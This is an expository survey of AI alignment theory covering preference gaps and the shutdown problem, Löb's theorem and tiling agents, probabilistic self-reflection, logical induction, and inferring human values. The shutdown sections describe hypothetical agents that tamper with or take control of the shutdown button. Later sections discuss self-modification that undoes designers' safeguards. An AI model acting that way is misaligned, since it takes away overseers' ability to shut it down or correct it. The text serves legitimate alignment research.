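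Wentworth and Lorell argue that the trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Raising one of the two probabilities makes the third option more common and raising the other makes it less common, so some combination leaves its frequency unchanged. If there is no such trio, a utility function can represent the preferences, so on this argument only utility maximizers have nothing to gain from a contract. An agent that satisfies POST has many such trios, since any two trajectories of the same length that it ranks differently form one with any trajectory of another length.

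Wentworth (2023) applies this to the shutdown button in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. L4 replaces mushroom, L5 replaces pepperoni and S replaces anchovy. The agent now arranges for someone to press the button in the cases where it would have found four facts. In some of the cases where it would have shut down early, it prevents the press and finds five facts instead. The overall chance of early shutdown is still 80 percent, but the agent has taken over the decision about when to shut down. Petersen calls this kind of completion "trammelling".

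Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. One is that the committee's members ignore the future while they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. This makes more sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the agent's preferences beforehand. The members must also agree on how likely each offer is, or there may be no probabilities that suit them both.

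### What an agent does when it has no preference

Thornley replies that the contract helps only because the committee follows the veto rule. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and expects a chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni will give up its mushroom pizza without any contract. If it doesn't expect the chance, it will miss it without knowing it, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

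Petersen traces the disagreement to the same assumption. Wentworth and Lorell's agent looks one step ahead and keeps what it has when it lacks a preference. Thornley's and Petersen's agents compare whole plans and may choose either of two plans when they lack a preference between them.

Wentworth objects that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley answers that it can treat each choice as a lottery over what might follow and apply the Caprice Rule to the lotteries. But in the pizza example, an agent that compares plans before it knows which pizza it will get must reject the plan of refusing both swaps, because the randomized contract is better for both members. Every plan that survives accepts at least one of the swaps for certain, so the agent behaves as if it had signed a contract, without needing one. This is harmless with pizza, but with the button it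 means that every surviving plan interferes, at least if the agent gives up nothing by interfering.

In the discussion of Petersen's theorems, Wentworth similarly objects that the rule seems to do all the trammelling at the start, when the agent picks its plan. Petersen replies that picking a plan is not the same as preferring it. If a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule could equally well have gone to the water. Wentworth answers that for shutdown, the agent's behaviour matters, not which other plans it could have chosen.

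Petersen also proves a limit on trammelling when an agent faces choices it had never considered. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. However many such choices the agent faces, the number of options among which it chooses arbitrarily will never be smaller than the number of classes. Under POST, each trajectory-length would be a class, so at least one trajectory of each length would remain among those options. The proof doesn't cover chance events, and Petersen had not yet combined the rule with Thornley's other conditions for shutdown.

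In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thornley concedes that resolute agents act in money pumps as if they had completed their preferences, but argues that this won't make them resist shutdown. Trammelling creates preferences where the agent had none but never reverses existing ones. If resisting leaves the agent worse off at every trajectory-length, the agent already prefers not to resist, so trammelling won't change that.

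That works against plain resistance but seems to fail against the pizza plan. Suppose early shutdown yields two facts, and the agent finds a tenth of a fact less each time it interferes with the button. If it leaves the button alone, it finds four facts when shutdown is late and two when it is early, which total 6 under Neutrality+. If it follows the plan, it finds 4.9 and about 1.98, which total about 6.88. The neutral agent therefore prefers to interfere, because the plan reserves the long trajectories for the cases where they are most valuable. An agent that waited to learn its situation before deciding would leave the button alone, since interfering would then only lose it a tenth of a fact. So the kind of planning that protects an agent from money pumps can also give it a reason to tamper with the button, and designers would need to limit how far ahead it commits.

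### Four kinds of stability

Theorists have mostly debated whether gaps in an agent's preferences survive attempts to exploit the agent. The gaps could also disappear when the agent modifies itself, gets more training, or builds other agents.

The existing proofs concern exploitation. Petersen's theorems show that an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences without suffering sure losses, provided it follows the right decision rule. The theorems apply to idealised agents, and designers would still have to train a real agent to follow the rule. The DReST experiments did not test how agents respond to money pumps.

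Self-modification is a harder problem. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to stop anyone from reversing that preference, because it would later choose Y, which looks worse to it now. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason. If it came to prefer X, it would choose X, which it doesn't object to now. Thornley called this a serious limitation in 2023. Thornley's later argument that POST is maintainable shows that money pumps don't give an agent a reason to fill its gaps, but designers would also like the agent to have a reason to keep them. One idea is to train it to value keeping its present preferences, but so far no proof or experiment supports this.

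Some experimental evidence bears on whether the gaps would survive further training. Wentworth suspects that a single reward number can't train gaps into an agent. The DReST experiments suggest otherwise, though the agents given an ordinary reward in those experiments developed no gaps. When an agent can always tell what state it is in, an ordinary reward always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness. Further training with an ordinary reward might therefore gradually remove the gaps. The experiments did not test this on agents already trained with DReST.

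Wentworth and Lorell's argument is strongest for successors, the agents that an agent builds, and nobody has proofs or experiments about these. Thornley grants that a far-sighted designer can sometimes improve the results of a short-sighted agent by completing its preferences. This doesn't always help, though. If A+ and B+ are equally likely to turn up later, and choosing A now forfeits A+ while choosing B forfeits B+, the agent misses an improvement half the time whichever it chooses. Thornley adds that human designers can decide to leave the preferences incomplete because they want the shutdown button to work. An agent that builds another agent has no such motive unless its own designers have given it one.

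### Hard choices in present-day systems

Gaps also matter for AI systems that have to balance several objectives. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that current AI agents can't recognise when two options have a gap between them, or are incommensurable. A self-driving car's planner, for example, combines safety, comfort and progress into a single score, using weights that engineers have tuned. Any two options then score either the same or differently, so the planner can't represent a gap. Some systems instead list every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Such a list can also include options that are equally good, or pairs where one is clearly better. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on it.

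Wang doubts that anyone can detect incommensurability from choices alone, because an agent that is indifferent or uncertain may also choose unpredictably. Wang also holds that a language model only plays the part of a decision-maker, even when it takes actions. Thornley's proposal avoids both difficulties by defining preference gaps in terms of behaviour. For a shutdown button, it doesn't matter whether the agent finds the choice hard, as long as the agent won't give anything up to influence whether the button is pressed.

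Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. If they all favour the same option, the agent prefers it. If they all rate two options equally, it is indifferent. If they disagree, the choice is hard, and a small improvement to one option won't settle it. Wang hasn't tested this idea. The design closely resembles Wentworth's committee, so Wentworth and Lorell's objection may also apply. If each model could veto a change, they might all gain from a randomized contract, and the agent would then stop treating those choices as hard.

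Wang also points out that people often resolve hard choices by deliberating until they form a preference, and that an AI agent would have to modify its own objectives to do the same. Designers would want to prevent this in an agent trained for POST, because if it formed a preference between a long trajectory and a short one, it would have a preference about when it shuts down.

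## Settling for probabilistic self-trust after Löb's theorem

An agent that builds a successor or rewrites its own code needs some idea of how the new version will behave. If the new version acts on proofs, the agent has to decide whether to trust them. Löb's theorem makes this difficult even when both versions use the same axioms and rules.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the claim that it has no proof. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite kind of sentence, one equivalent to the claim that it does have a proof. Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general theorem. Write □A for the arithmetical formula that holds exactly when Peano arithmetic proves A. Löb's theorem is:

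If Peano arithmetic proves □A → A, then it proves A.

Everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true, so □A → A is true for every A. But by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove □A → A only if it can prove A. If A is 0 = 1, then □A → A is equivalent to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's.

The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out in full, needs three facts about provability:

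- If Peano arithmetic proves A, it also proves □A.
- It proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- It proves □A → □□A.

Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a sentence L such that Peano arithmetic proves L ↔ (□L → A). Suppose Peano arithmetic also proves □A → A.

1. It proves L → (□L → A), so by the first two facts it proves □L → (□□L → □A).
2. By the third fact it proves □L → □□L, and therefore □L → □A.
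3. Together with the supposition, this gives □L → A.
4. But □L → A is equivalent to L. So Peano arithmetic proves L, and by the first fact it proves □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, it proves A.

The same argument works for any formal system that has these three properties, which includes every standard system with enough arithmetic.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only if its formal system S proves that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that uses S and follows the same rule. Before it does so, it needs a proof that whatever the successor does will be safe. It knows that the successor will take an action b only if S proves Safe(b), so it needs

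□Safe(b) → Safe(b)

for every action b. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only for actions that it can already prove safe. The agent would have to check in advance everything the successor might do, and then there is little point in having a successor that can find proofs for itself.

Adding the missing trust as an axiom makes the system inconsistent. If designers extend S with the assumption that everything the extended system proves is true, then by Löb's theorem the extended system proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

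*Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work appeared, calls the failure of trust the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

One workaround is to use systems of descending strength. S₁ is S₀ plus the assumption that whatever S₀ proves is true, S₂ adds the same assumption about S₁, and so on. Turing and Feferman studied similar progressions, but here the agents move down them. An agent that uses S₅ can approve a successor that uses S₄, which can approve one that uses S₃, but an agent that uses S₀ can't approve any successor. Starting with S₁₀₀₀ only delays reaching S₀, and every new version can prove less than the one that built it.

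In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two ways to keep such a chain going forever. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes them as infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can prove that activating the next is justified, and none falls below a level of deductive power fixed at the start. Above that minimum, a successor could still be weaker than its builder.

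*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests another workaround, letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then needs to trust only the second one's judgement, and the paper justifies this trust using a notion of assertibility that differs from provability. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with research on tiling, similarly would be more excited about research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and lets the rest of the system become very powerful. Such an agent can't improve the fixed part, though designers worried about safety may consider that an advantage.

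### Tarski's theorem and a way round it

Another response is to stop asking for certainty. It began with Alfred Tarski's theorem, published in the 1930s, that no consistent and sufficiently expressive theory can contain its own truth predicate. Such a predicate would have to satisfy True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ, where ⌜φ⌝ is the code number the theory uses to refer to φ. But the theory would also contain a liar sentence G equivalent to ¬True(⌜G⌝), so G would be true if and only if it were not true.

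*Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents two standard responses. One is to use a series of metalanguages, each able to define truth only for the languages below it. The other is to accept that some sentences are undefined, meaning neither true nor false. According to MIRI, the drawback of the second is that the language can't test whether a sentence is undefined, and many useful statements become undefined along with the paradoxes.

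Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed replacing truth with probability. Let P assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. They require P to be coherent, which means that P(φ) is the share of possible models in which φ is true, under some way of weighting the models. Theorems then have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0. Ideally, the theory would also describe P correctly. For all rational numbers a and b,

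a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

On the left, P is the actual function. Inside the brackets on the right, P is a symbol in the language that is supposed to stand for the function.

No coherent P satisfies this. Let G be equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1, so that G is true exactly when its own probability is below 1.

- If P(G) < 1, then "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" has probability 1. But that is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1.
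- If P(G) = 1, then "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" has probability 1, so by the reverse direction P(G) < 1.

Christiano and colleagues kept only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The first case still leads to a contradiction, so P(G) must be 1. The second no longer does, because it relied on the direction they gave up. The drawback appears in the probabilities P assigns to statements about G. Since 1 lies between 0.999 and 1.001, "P(⌜G⌝) > 0.999" has probability 1, and so does the same statement with any number of nines. But G also has probability 1, and so does the equivalent statement "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". An agent with these probabilities would be certain that its probability for G falls short of 1 by some amount smaller than every positive fraction. Its probability for G is in fact exactly 1, so the agent is certain of something false, though its error is infinitesimal.

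*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, uses a sentence that is easier to picture, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The statement is true if the agent gives it 29 percent and false if the agent gives it 30 percent. Under the weakened principle, the agent gives it 30 percent. The agent is certain that this probability is between 29.99 and 30.001 percent, but thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is slightly below 30 percent.

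A slightly looser version of the reverse direction holds. If "a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b" has any positive probability, then P(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive. So an agent can know its own probabilities to within a millionth, or any other margin above zero, but not exactly. In the discussion of the announcement, one of the researchers called this lack of exactness a modest limitation and compared it to programming, where it is unwise to rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

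Yudkowsky recalls that the group spent a week at a workshop proving that version after version of Christiano's idea couldn't work before they found the weakened principle. They kept going because the idea seemed like something a rational agent ought to be able to do. Had they stopped, Yudkowsky writes, the outcome would have been "just another batch of impossibility results".

### Why such probabilities exist

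The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also underlies a standard proof that games have equilibria. The theorem applies to convex sets, where the average of any two members is also a member. The assignments that describe themselves correctly don't form a convex set. Suppose one of them gives φ a probability of 0.2 and is certain that P(⌜φ⌝) is near 0.2, while another gives φ a probability of 0.8 and is certain that P(⌜φ⌝) is near 0.8. Their average gives φ a probability of 0.5 but gives "P(⌜φ⌝) is near 0.2" and "P(⌜φ⌝) is near 0.8" a 50 percent chance each, so it describes itself incorrectly.

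The proof therefore separates the assignment that does the describing from the one it describes. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* gives the main steps:

1. Take the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the axioms of the theory. This set is convex, and it is also compact, which roughly means that limits of its members stay inside it.
2. For any assignment P′ in the set, list every true statement of the form a < P′(φ) < b. Let f(P′) be the set of assignments that give probability 1 to everything on the list, reading the symbol P as a name for P′.
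3. f(P′) is never empty, and it is convex, because two assignments that agree with the same list have an average that agrees with it too.
4. With one further condition on f, Kakutani's theorem guarantees a P that belongs to f(P). This P gives probability 1 to every statement on the list of facts about itself.

The proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no algorithm for computing one. P also can't assign probability 1 to the general claim that it obeys the reflection principle, since a contradiction would follow. So an agent that used P would describe itself almost perfectly without being certain that it does, which is awkward when it has to decide whether to trust a successor of the same design. Yudkowsky said in his announcement that the Löbian obstacle remains unresolved, and that resolving it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of an agent using it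 to modify itself.

### What happens to Löb's theorem

The infinitesimal error also stops Löb's argument. If "A is provable" is replaced with "A has a probability of at least 1 − b", the third fact about provability would require the agent to be certain that A has a probability of at least 1 − b whenever it does. Under the weakened principle, an agent whose probability for A is exactly 1 − b can be certain only of a slightly lower bound. Step 4 then fails, because it needs □L → A to be the statement that L is equivalent to. Because of the lower bound, the argument reaches A only from the assumption that L has a probability somewhat higher than 1 − b, which is not enough to establish L.

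No other proof could repair this, because the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false. The sentence 0 = 1 is a counterexample. Its probability is 0, which lies between −1 and 0.9, so the reflection principle gives probability 1 to "P(⌜0 = 1⌝) < 0.9". The statement "if P(⌜0 = 1⌝) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1" therefore also has probability 1, because its condition fails. If Löb's theorem carried over, 0 = 1 would have probability 1, contradicting its probability of 0. This agent can thus be certain that it doesn't find 0 = 1 likely, even though Peano arithmetic can't prove that it never proves 0 = 1.

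### Objections to the construction

One reader of the draft suspected that the theorem still relied on a metalanguage, since the researchers hadn't shown that the language could define P. The reader also pointed out that the theorem was trivial as written, because it covered only sentences that don't mention P, and for those, P could take just the values 0 and 1. The researchers replied that the statement of the theorem was missing a prime mark, and that their proof covered the extended language, which includes sentences about P. In that language, P can't take only the values 0 and 1. If a sentence G is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 0.5, giving G a probability of 0 would make it certain, and giving it a probability of 1 would make it certainly false.

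The correction answers the charge of triviality but only partly resolves the suspicion about metalanguages. The language contains a symbol that matches P almost perfectly, which Tarski's theorem might have seemed to forbid. But it doesn't contain a definition of P, and only mathematicians reasoning from outside can be certain of the general principle that connects the symbol to P.

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, raises a more technical objection. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, 2, …, n has it. The construction badly violates this condition, as the sentence G from above shows. The agent is certain that P(⌜G⌝) is below 1. Any real number below 1 is also below 1 − 1/n for some n, so the agent gives probability 1 to there being an n for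 which P(⌜G⌝) is below 1 − 1/n. Yet it gives probability 0 to this being true of any particular n.

An agent that uses P to make decisions can also choose badly, even if P describes its own probabilities correctly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement gives an example with two options. Option B yields 5. Option A yields 10 unless G is true, in which case it yields nothing, and G is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 0.1. The probability of G is 0.1, so A should be worth 9. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. The reflection principle doesn't constrain what it believes about cases with probability 0, so it may believe that if it did choose A, G would probably be true. A then looks worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as it expected.

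### Ranges instead of infinitesimals

People can produce self-referential sentences by accident, which is a problem for those who would prefer to ban them. In Campbell-Moore's example, Smith, a candidate for Prime Minister, professes little confidence in anything the eventual winner says that day. If Smith wins, the remark was about itself. A hierarchy of languages also rules out harmless statements, such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure about something."

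Campbell-Moore instead adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which evaluates sentences in stages. At first, only sentences that don't mention truth or probability have a value. At the next stage, sentences about those sentences get one, and so on, until another stage would change nothing. The liar sentence never gets a value, because it would need to have one already.

To handle probability, Campbell-Moore evaluates each sentence in several possible worlds. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and a sentence is true in one, false in another and has no value in the third. Its probability is then a range from 1/3 to 2/3. The claim that the probability is at least 0.3 is true, the claim that it is at least 0.7 is false, and the claim that it is at least 0.5 has no value. The range for the liar sentence is from 0 to 1.

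This approach also allows a form of introspection, the principle that an agent whose probability for φ is at least α is certain of that fact. The direct statement of this principle is inconsistent with the ordinary laws of probability, as the sentence G showed. Campbell-Moore proves that a version stated with a truth predicate is consistent. In this version, if it is true that the probability of φ is at least α, then that claim has probability 1. A version of the Gaifman condition also holds if the probabilities of the worlds meet a standard requirement.

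Campbell-Moore's agent can be certain of exact bounds on its probabilities and avoids the strange beliefs about numbers that nobody can name. But for some sentences it has only a range of probabilities, and a range from 0 to 1 is useless for making a decision. MIRI's complaint about undefined sentences applies here too. Christiano and colleagues' approach seems better suited to an agent that has to act, and Campbell-Moore's to someone who wants to know which claims about probability are consistent.

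### Reflective oracles and logical induction

Christiano and colleagues' result inspired later work that applied the same idea to computer programs. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program outputs 1 with probability above p, even if that program consults the same oracle. It answers correctly if the probability is above or below p, and may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

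A program can ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. No oracle with a fixed answer could be right about this program. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time. The random answer is allowed because the probability is exactly one half. A fixed-point theorem again guarantees that such an oracle exists.

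With a reflective oracle, an agent can reason about a world that contains equally powerful agents, including copies of itself. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, can't do this because it considers only computable worlds and isn't itself computable. Agents with reflective oracles can also reach the equilibria of classical game theory if they know enough about each other. But no computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, and the oracle answers questions about what programs output, not about whether to trust a proof.

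In 2016, researchers finally supplied an algorithm, called logical induction. Each day, a logical inductor gives every mathematical sentence a probability and treats it as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true. A theorem prover gradually settles the bets. The prices must be set so that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. This makes the probabilities coherent in the long run, because traders could profit endlessly from lasting inconsistencies.

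The condition also constrains the prices of liar sentences. Suppose each day has a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own price that day is below 0.3. If their prices stayed around 0.25, these sentences would be true, and a trader could keep buying them at 0.25 and collecting 1. If their prices stayed around 0.35, the sentences would be false, and a trader could keep selling them. So their prices approach 0.3.

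A logical inductor also comes to trust its future self. If it learns only that its later probability for a sentence will be above 0.9, its present probability for that sentence will be at least about 0.9. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent assumes only that its later beliefs will be about as reliable as they are confident, not that they will all be true. But the guarantees hold in the limit, with no bound on how long an agent has to wait before it can rely on them, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

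### Recent work on successors

A property tiles if agents that have it never choose a modification that would remove it. Tiling requires an agent that can modify itself to trust its future beliefs and also to expect that its future self will choose well. *Seeking Collaborators* calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

In 2025 Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved a tiling theorem for agents that use updateless decision theory. Such an agent judges each action from the standpoint of its original beliefs, as part of a policy for every situation it might have met. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* states the theorem as

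E(u | π(o) = m) ≤ max E(u | π(o) = a),

where u is utility, π(o) is what the agent does when it observes o, m is any action that modifies the agent, and a runs over the actions that don't. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

An agent that modifies itself is in effect taking an ordinary action now and fixing what it will do later. If it expects to choose at least as well when the time comes, it gains nothing by fixing the choice in advance. This argument assumes that outcomes depend only on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. It also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, which no real agent does.

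*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to remove this last assumption. It shows that if the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, no self-modification can look better than the best alternative by more than ε. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, an agent that underestimates itself by 0.02 might modify itself for an apparent gain of at most 0.02. The paper then replaces omniscience with a logical inductor that learns from experience, and proves that the apparent advantage of self-modification averages to zero over time. The proof also assumes, roughly, that the agent's actions in different situations are independent. One can drop the independence assumption by settling for less than the best possible policy, or by requiring the agent to keep exploring.

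An average error that approaches zero is a weak guarantee when one mistake can be permanent. Suppose the agent is badly wrong on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. This is 10 percent of the first 100 days but only 0.1 percent of the first million, so its average error can still approach zero. A single irreversible modification on one of those days would be enough to undo the property the designers wanted to preserve. The theorem also rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might still modify itself, much as an agent with gaps in its preferences has no reason to stop them from being filled.

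In working notes, Abram Demski (2025) tries to improve on the earlier theorems by letting instances of the same agent communicate. The first proof sketch was wrong, and Demski started again several times while testing how much Claude 4 could help with the details. In the outline of a research programme, Demski writes that there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

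Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is more pessimistic. The paper applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe, instead of to safety itself, to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every system now certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a more capable supervisor doesn't help, because any supervisor able to check a general intelligence would itself be one and would need its own supervisor. The paper concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

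That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, a program that switches daily between two harmless behaviours never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will stay harmless. A tiling agent only needs a proof about the successor it is considering, and if it can't find one, it can choose not to build that successor.

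## Adding normative assumptions to infer what an agent values

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about itself, but an agent faces a different limit when it has to work out what somebody else wants. Few people could write down their goals in full, so researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer goals from behaviour. Most of their methods assume that people choose optimally, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, and an observer who doesn't know what these are can't tell them apart from preferences.

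### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split the source of a person's behaviour into two parts. A reward function R represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p represents how well or badly the person pursues what they want, and turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

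Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Even then, every reward function R is compatible with π, because there is always a planner that produces π from R. For example, one planner produces π whatever reward function it is given.

Suppose someone says every morning that they want to lose weight, and eats cake every afternoon. The top row below shows the explanation most people would give. The explanations in the other rows predict exactly the same behavior.

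| Pair | How the person chooses | What the person wants | What an assistant that maximizes the reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Sensibly, but gives in to temptation | To lose weight | Keeps cake away |
| (p_g, R_π) | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for whatever π does, such as announcing a diet or eating cake | Makes sure that both continue |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus one point for whatever π does | Prevents both, along with everything else the person usually does |
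| (p_π, 0) | Follows π whatever the reward | Nothing | Has no reason to do anything |
| (−p, −R) | As a weak-willed person with the opposite goal would | To gain weight | Brings more cake |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. The last pair comes from negating both the planner and the reward function, which can be done to any explanation. If −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

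An assistant that chooses the wrong pair can serve the person very badly. Its regret is how much worse it does than the best it could have done, measured by the person's true reward. Suppose that eating cake is worth −1 to the person and refusing it is worth 1, or the other way round, and that the assistant serves cake with probability q. Its regret is 2q in the first case and 2(1 − q) in the second. These add up to 2, the maximum regret, so at least one of them must be 1 or more. In general, a policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and the worst policy, which is the maximum regret. So whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half the maximum regret.

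Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. A NIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) therefore saw little novelty in the bound and recommended emphasising the paper's other result, about simplicity.

### The ordinary ambiguity of rewards

Researchers had long known that even a perfectly rational person's behaviour doesn't determine their reward function. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what is best to do, so this ambiguity is harmless. Ambiguity also arises when a person never faces a choice that would reveal a preference. For example, if someone has only one road to work, taking it doesn't show whether they like the scenery. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result of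 this sort by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, who showed that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a method can match an expert's behaviour without identifying the weights.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the usual models of behaviour, this ambiguity does no harm as long as a machine uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but nobody can guarantee good results in a new one. If the person is rational, observing them in many environments resolves the ambiguity, but this doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. An observer could move the cake to another room or offer fruit beside it, but each new observation only reveals more of π, and the degenerate pairs fit all of π by construction.

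### Preferring simpler explanations

The degenerate pairs look contrived, so a natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. Their argument that this doesn't help has three steps:

1. Given any pair that explains π, a program can compute π by applying the planner to the reward. This takes only a few extra symbols, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c for some small c.
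2. Given π, a program can construct a degenerate pair by adding the greedy planner and the rule "one point for doing what π does". So K(p_g, R_π) ≤ K(π) + c.
3. Therefore K(p_g, R_π) ≤ K(p, R) + 2c.

No explanation, including the true one, can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. If π takes a million bits to describe and c is 100 bits, the true explanation can be at most 200 bits shorter than a degenerate one.

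But the standard way to favour simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a pair 200 bits longer than the true one would have almost no chance. If the true pair were the shortest way to generate π, the degenerate pairs would therefore still be very improbable. The double negation of the true pair would be harder to rule out. If two minus signs added five bits, it would be 1/32, or about 3 percent, as probable as the true pair, which is uncomfortably high for the hypothesis that a person wants the opposite of everything they want.

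The case against simplicity therefore depends on the true pair being much longer than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but don't prove. They point out that the true pair has to contain the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct explanation has to separate the mistake from the preference in each price. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because the person in them makes either no mistakes or only mistakes. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order in which questions are asked. This suggests that no simple rule derives them from π, and nobody has found one in thousands of years of trying.

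One of the NIPS reviewers called an earlier form of this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the authors' reply convincing. A gap remains, because the true pair may be very complicated and still be the shortest description that yields π, which is also very complicated. If the brain worked by pursuing goals through a set of biased shortcuts, those goals and shortcuts might be the most compact description of behaviour. That would require the brain to divide neatly into one part for goals and another for planning, which seems unlikely.

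The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a specially designed language the true pair could be a single symbol. A critic might therefore also suspect that the result depends entirely on the choice of simplicity measure. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that steps like those above be short. This seems fair, since anyone who could design such a language would already know the true pair.

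Other measures don't obviously do better. Penalising slow programs doesn't count against the indifferent planner p_π, because it takes no longer to run than π itself. Penalising only complicated planners, or only complicated rewards, doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but a new degenerate pair could meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

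### Whether science has the same problem

Scientists also choose among theories that fit the same data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, describes a hypothetical theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Because the two theories make the same predictions, no observation could favour one over the other, and choosing either does no practical harm. But two theories of what a person wants can make all the same predictions and still lead to very different results once a machine acts on them.

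A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day and has never taken heroin. Perhaps they would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it, so the coffee is a mistake. Or perhaps avoiding heroin is the mistake, since after trying it they would behave like someone who wants it. Both theories can fit everything the person does, but an assistant acting on the first would help them cut down on coffee, while one acting on the second would bring them heroin.

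A better comparison is with how physicists divide the history of the world into laws and starting conditions. They could in principle put everything into the laws, just as p_π puts everything into the planner, but they need the right division to say what would have happened under other starting conditions. Physicists can set up new starting conditions and check whether the same laws hold, but it is much harder to give a person new values and check whether the same planner is at work.

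### Where the assumptions come from

Three premises conflict: the observer has only behaviour to go on, it assumes nothing about the person except that simpler explanations are more likely, and it can find out what the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann give up the second. They note that people constantly judge each other's goals and failings and often agree, even though the theorem applies to people as well as machines. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These assumptions are normative because they concern what counts as a value or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann see the need for them as a case of David Hume's principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone.

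Psychologists have documented hundreds of biases, but they observe only behaviour, which doesn't supply the missing facts. Irrelevant digits and taste both change what people will pay for chocolate, and calling the first effect a bias and the second a preference requires a view about what people value. Some researchers explain biases as efficient shortcuts for the environments in which humans evolved, but this wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly the same as what evolution selected for.

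### Assuming that people choose well
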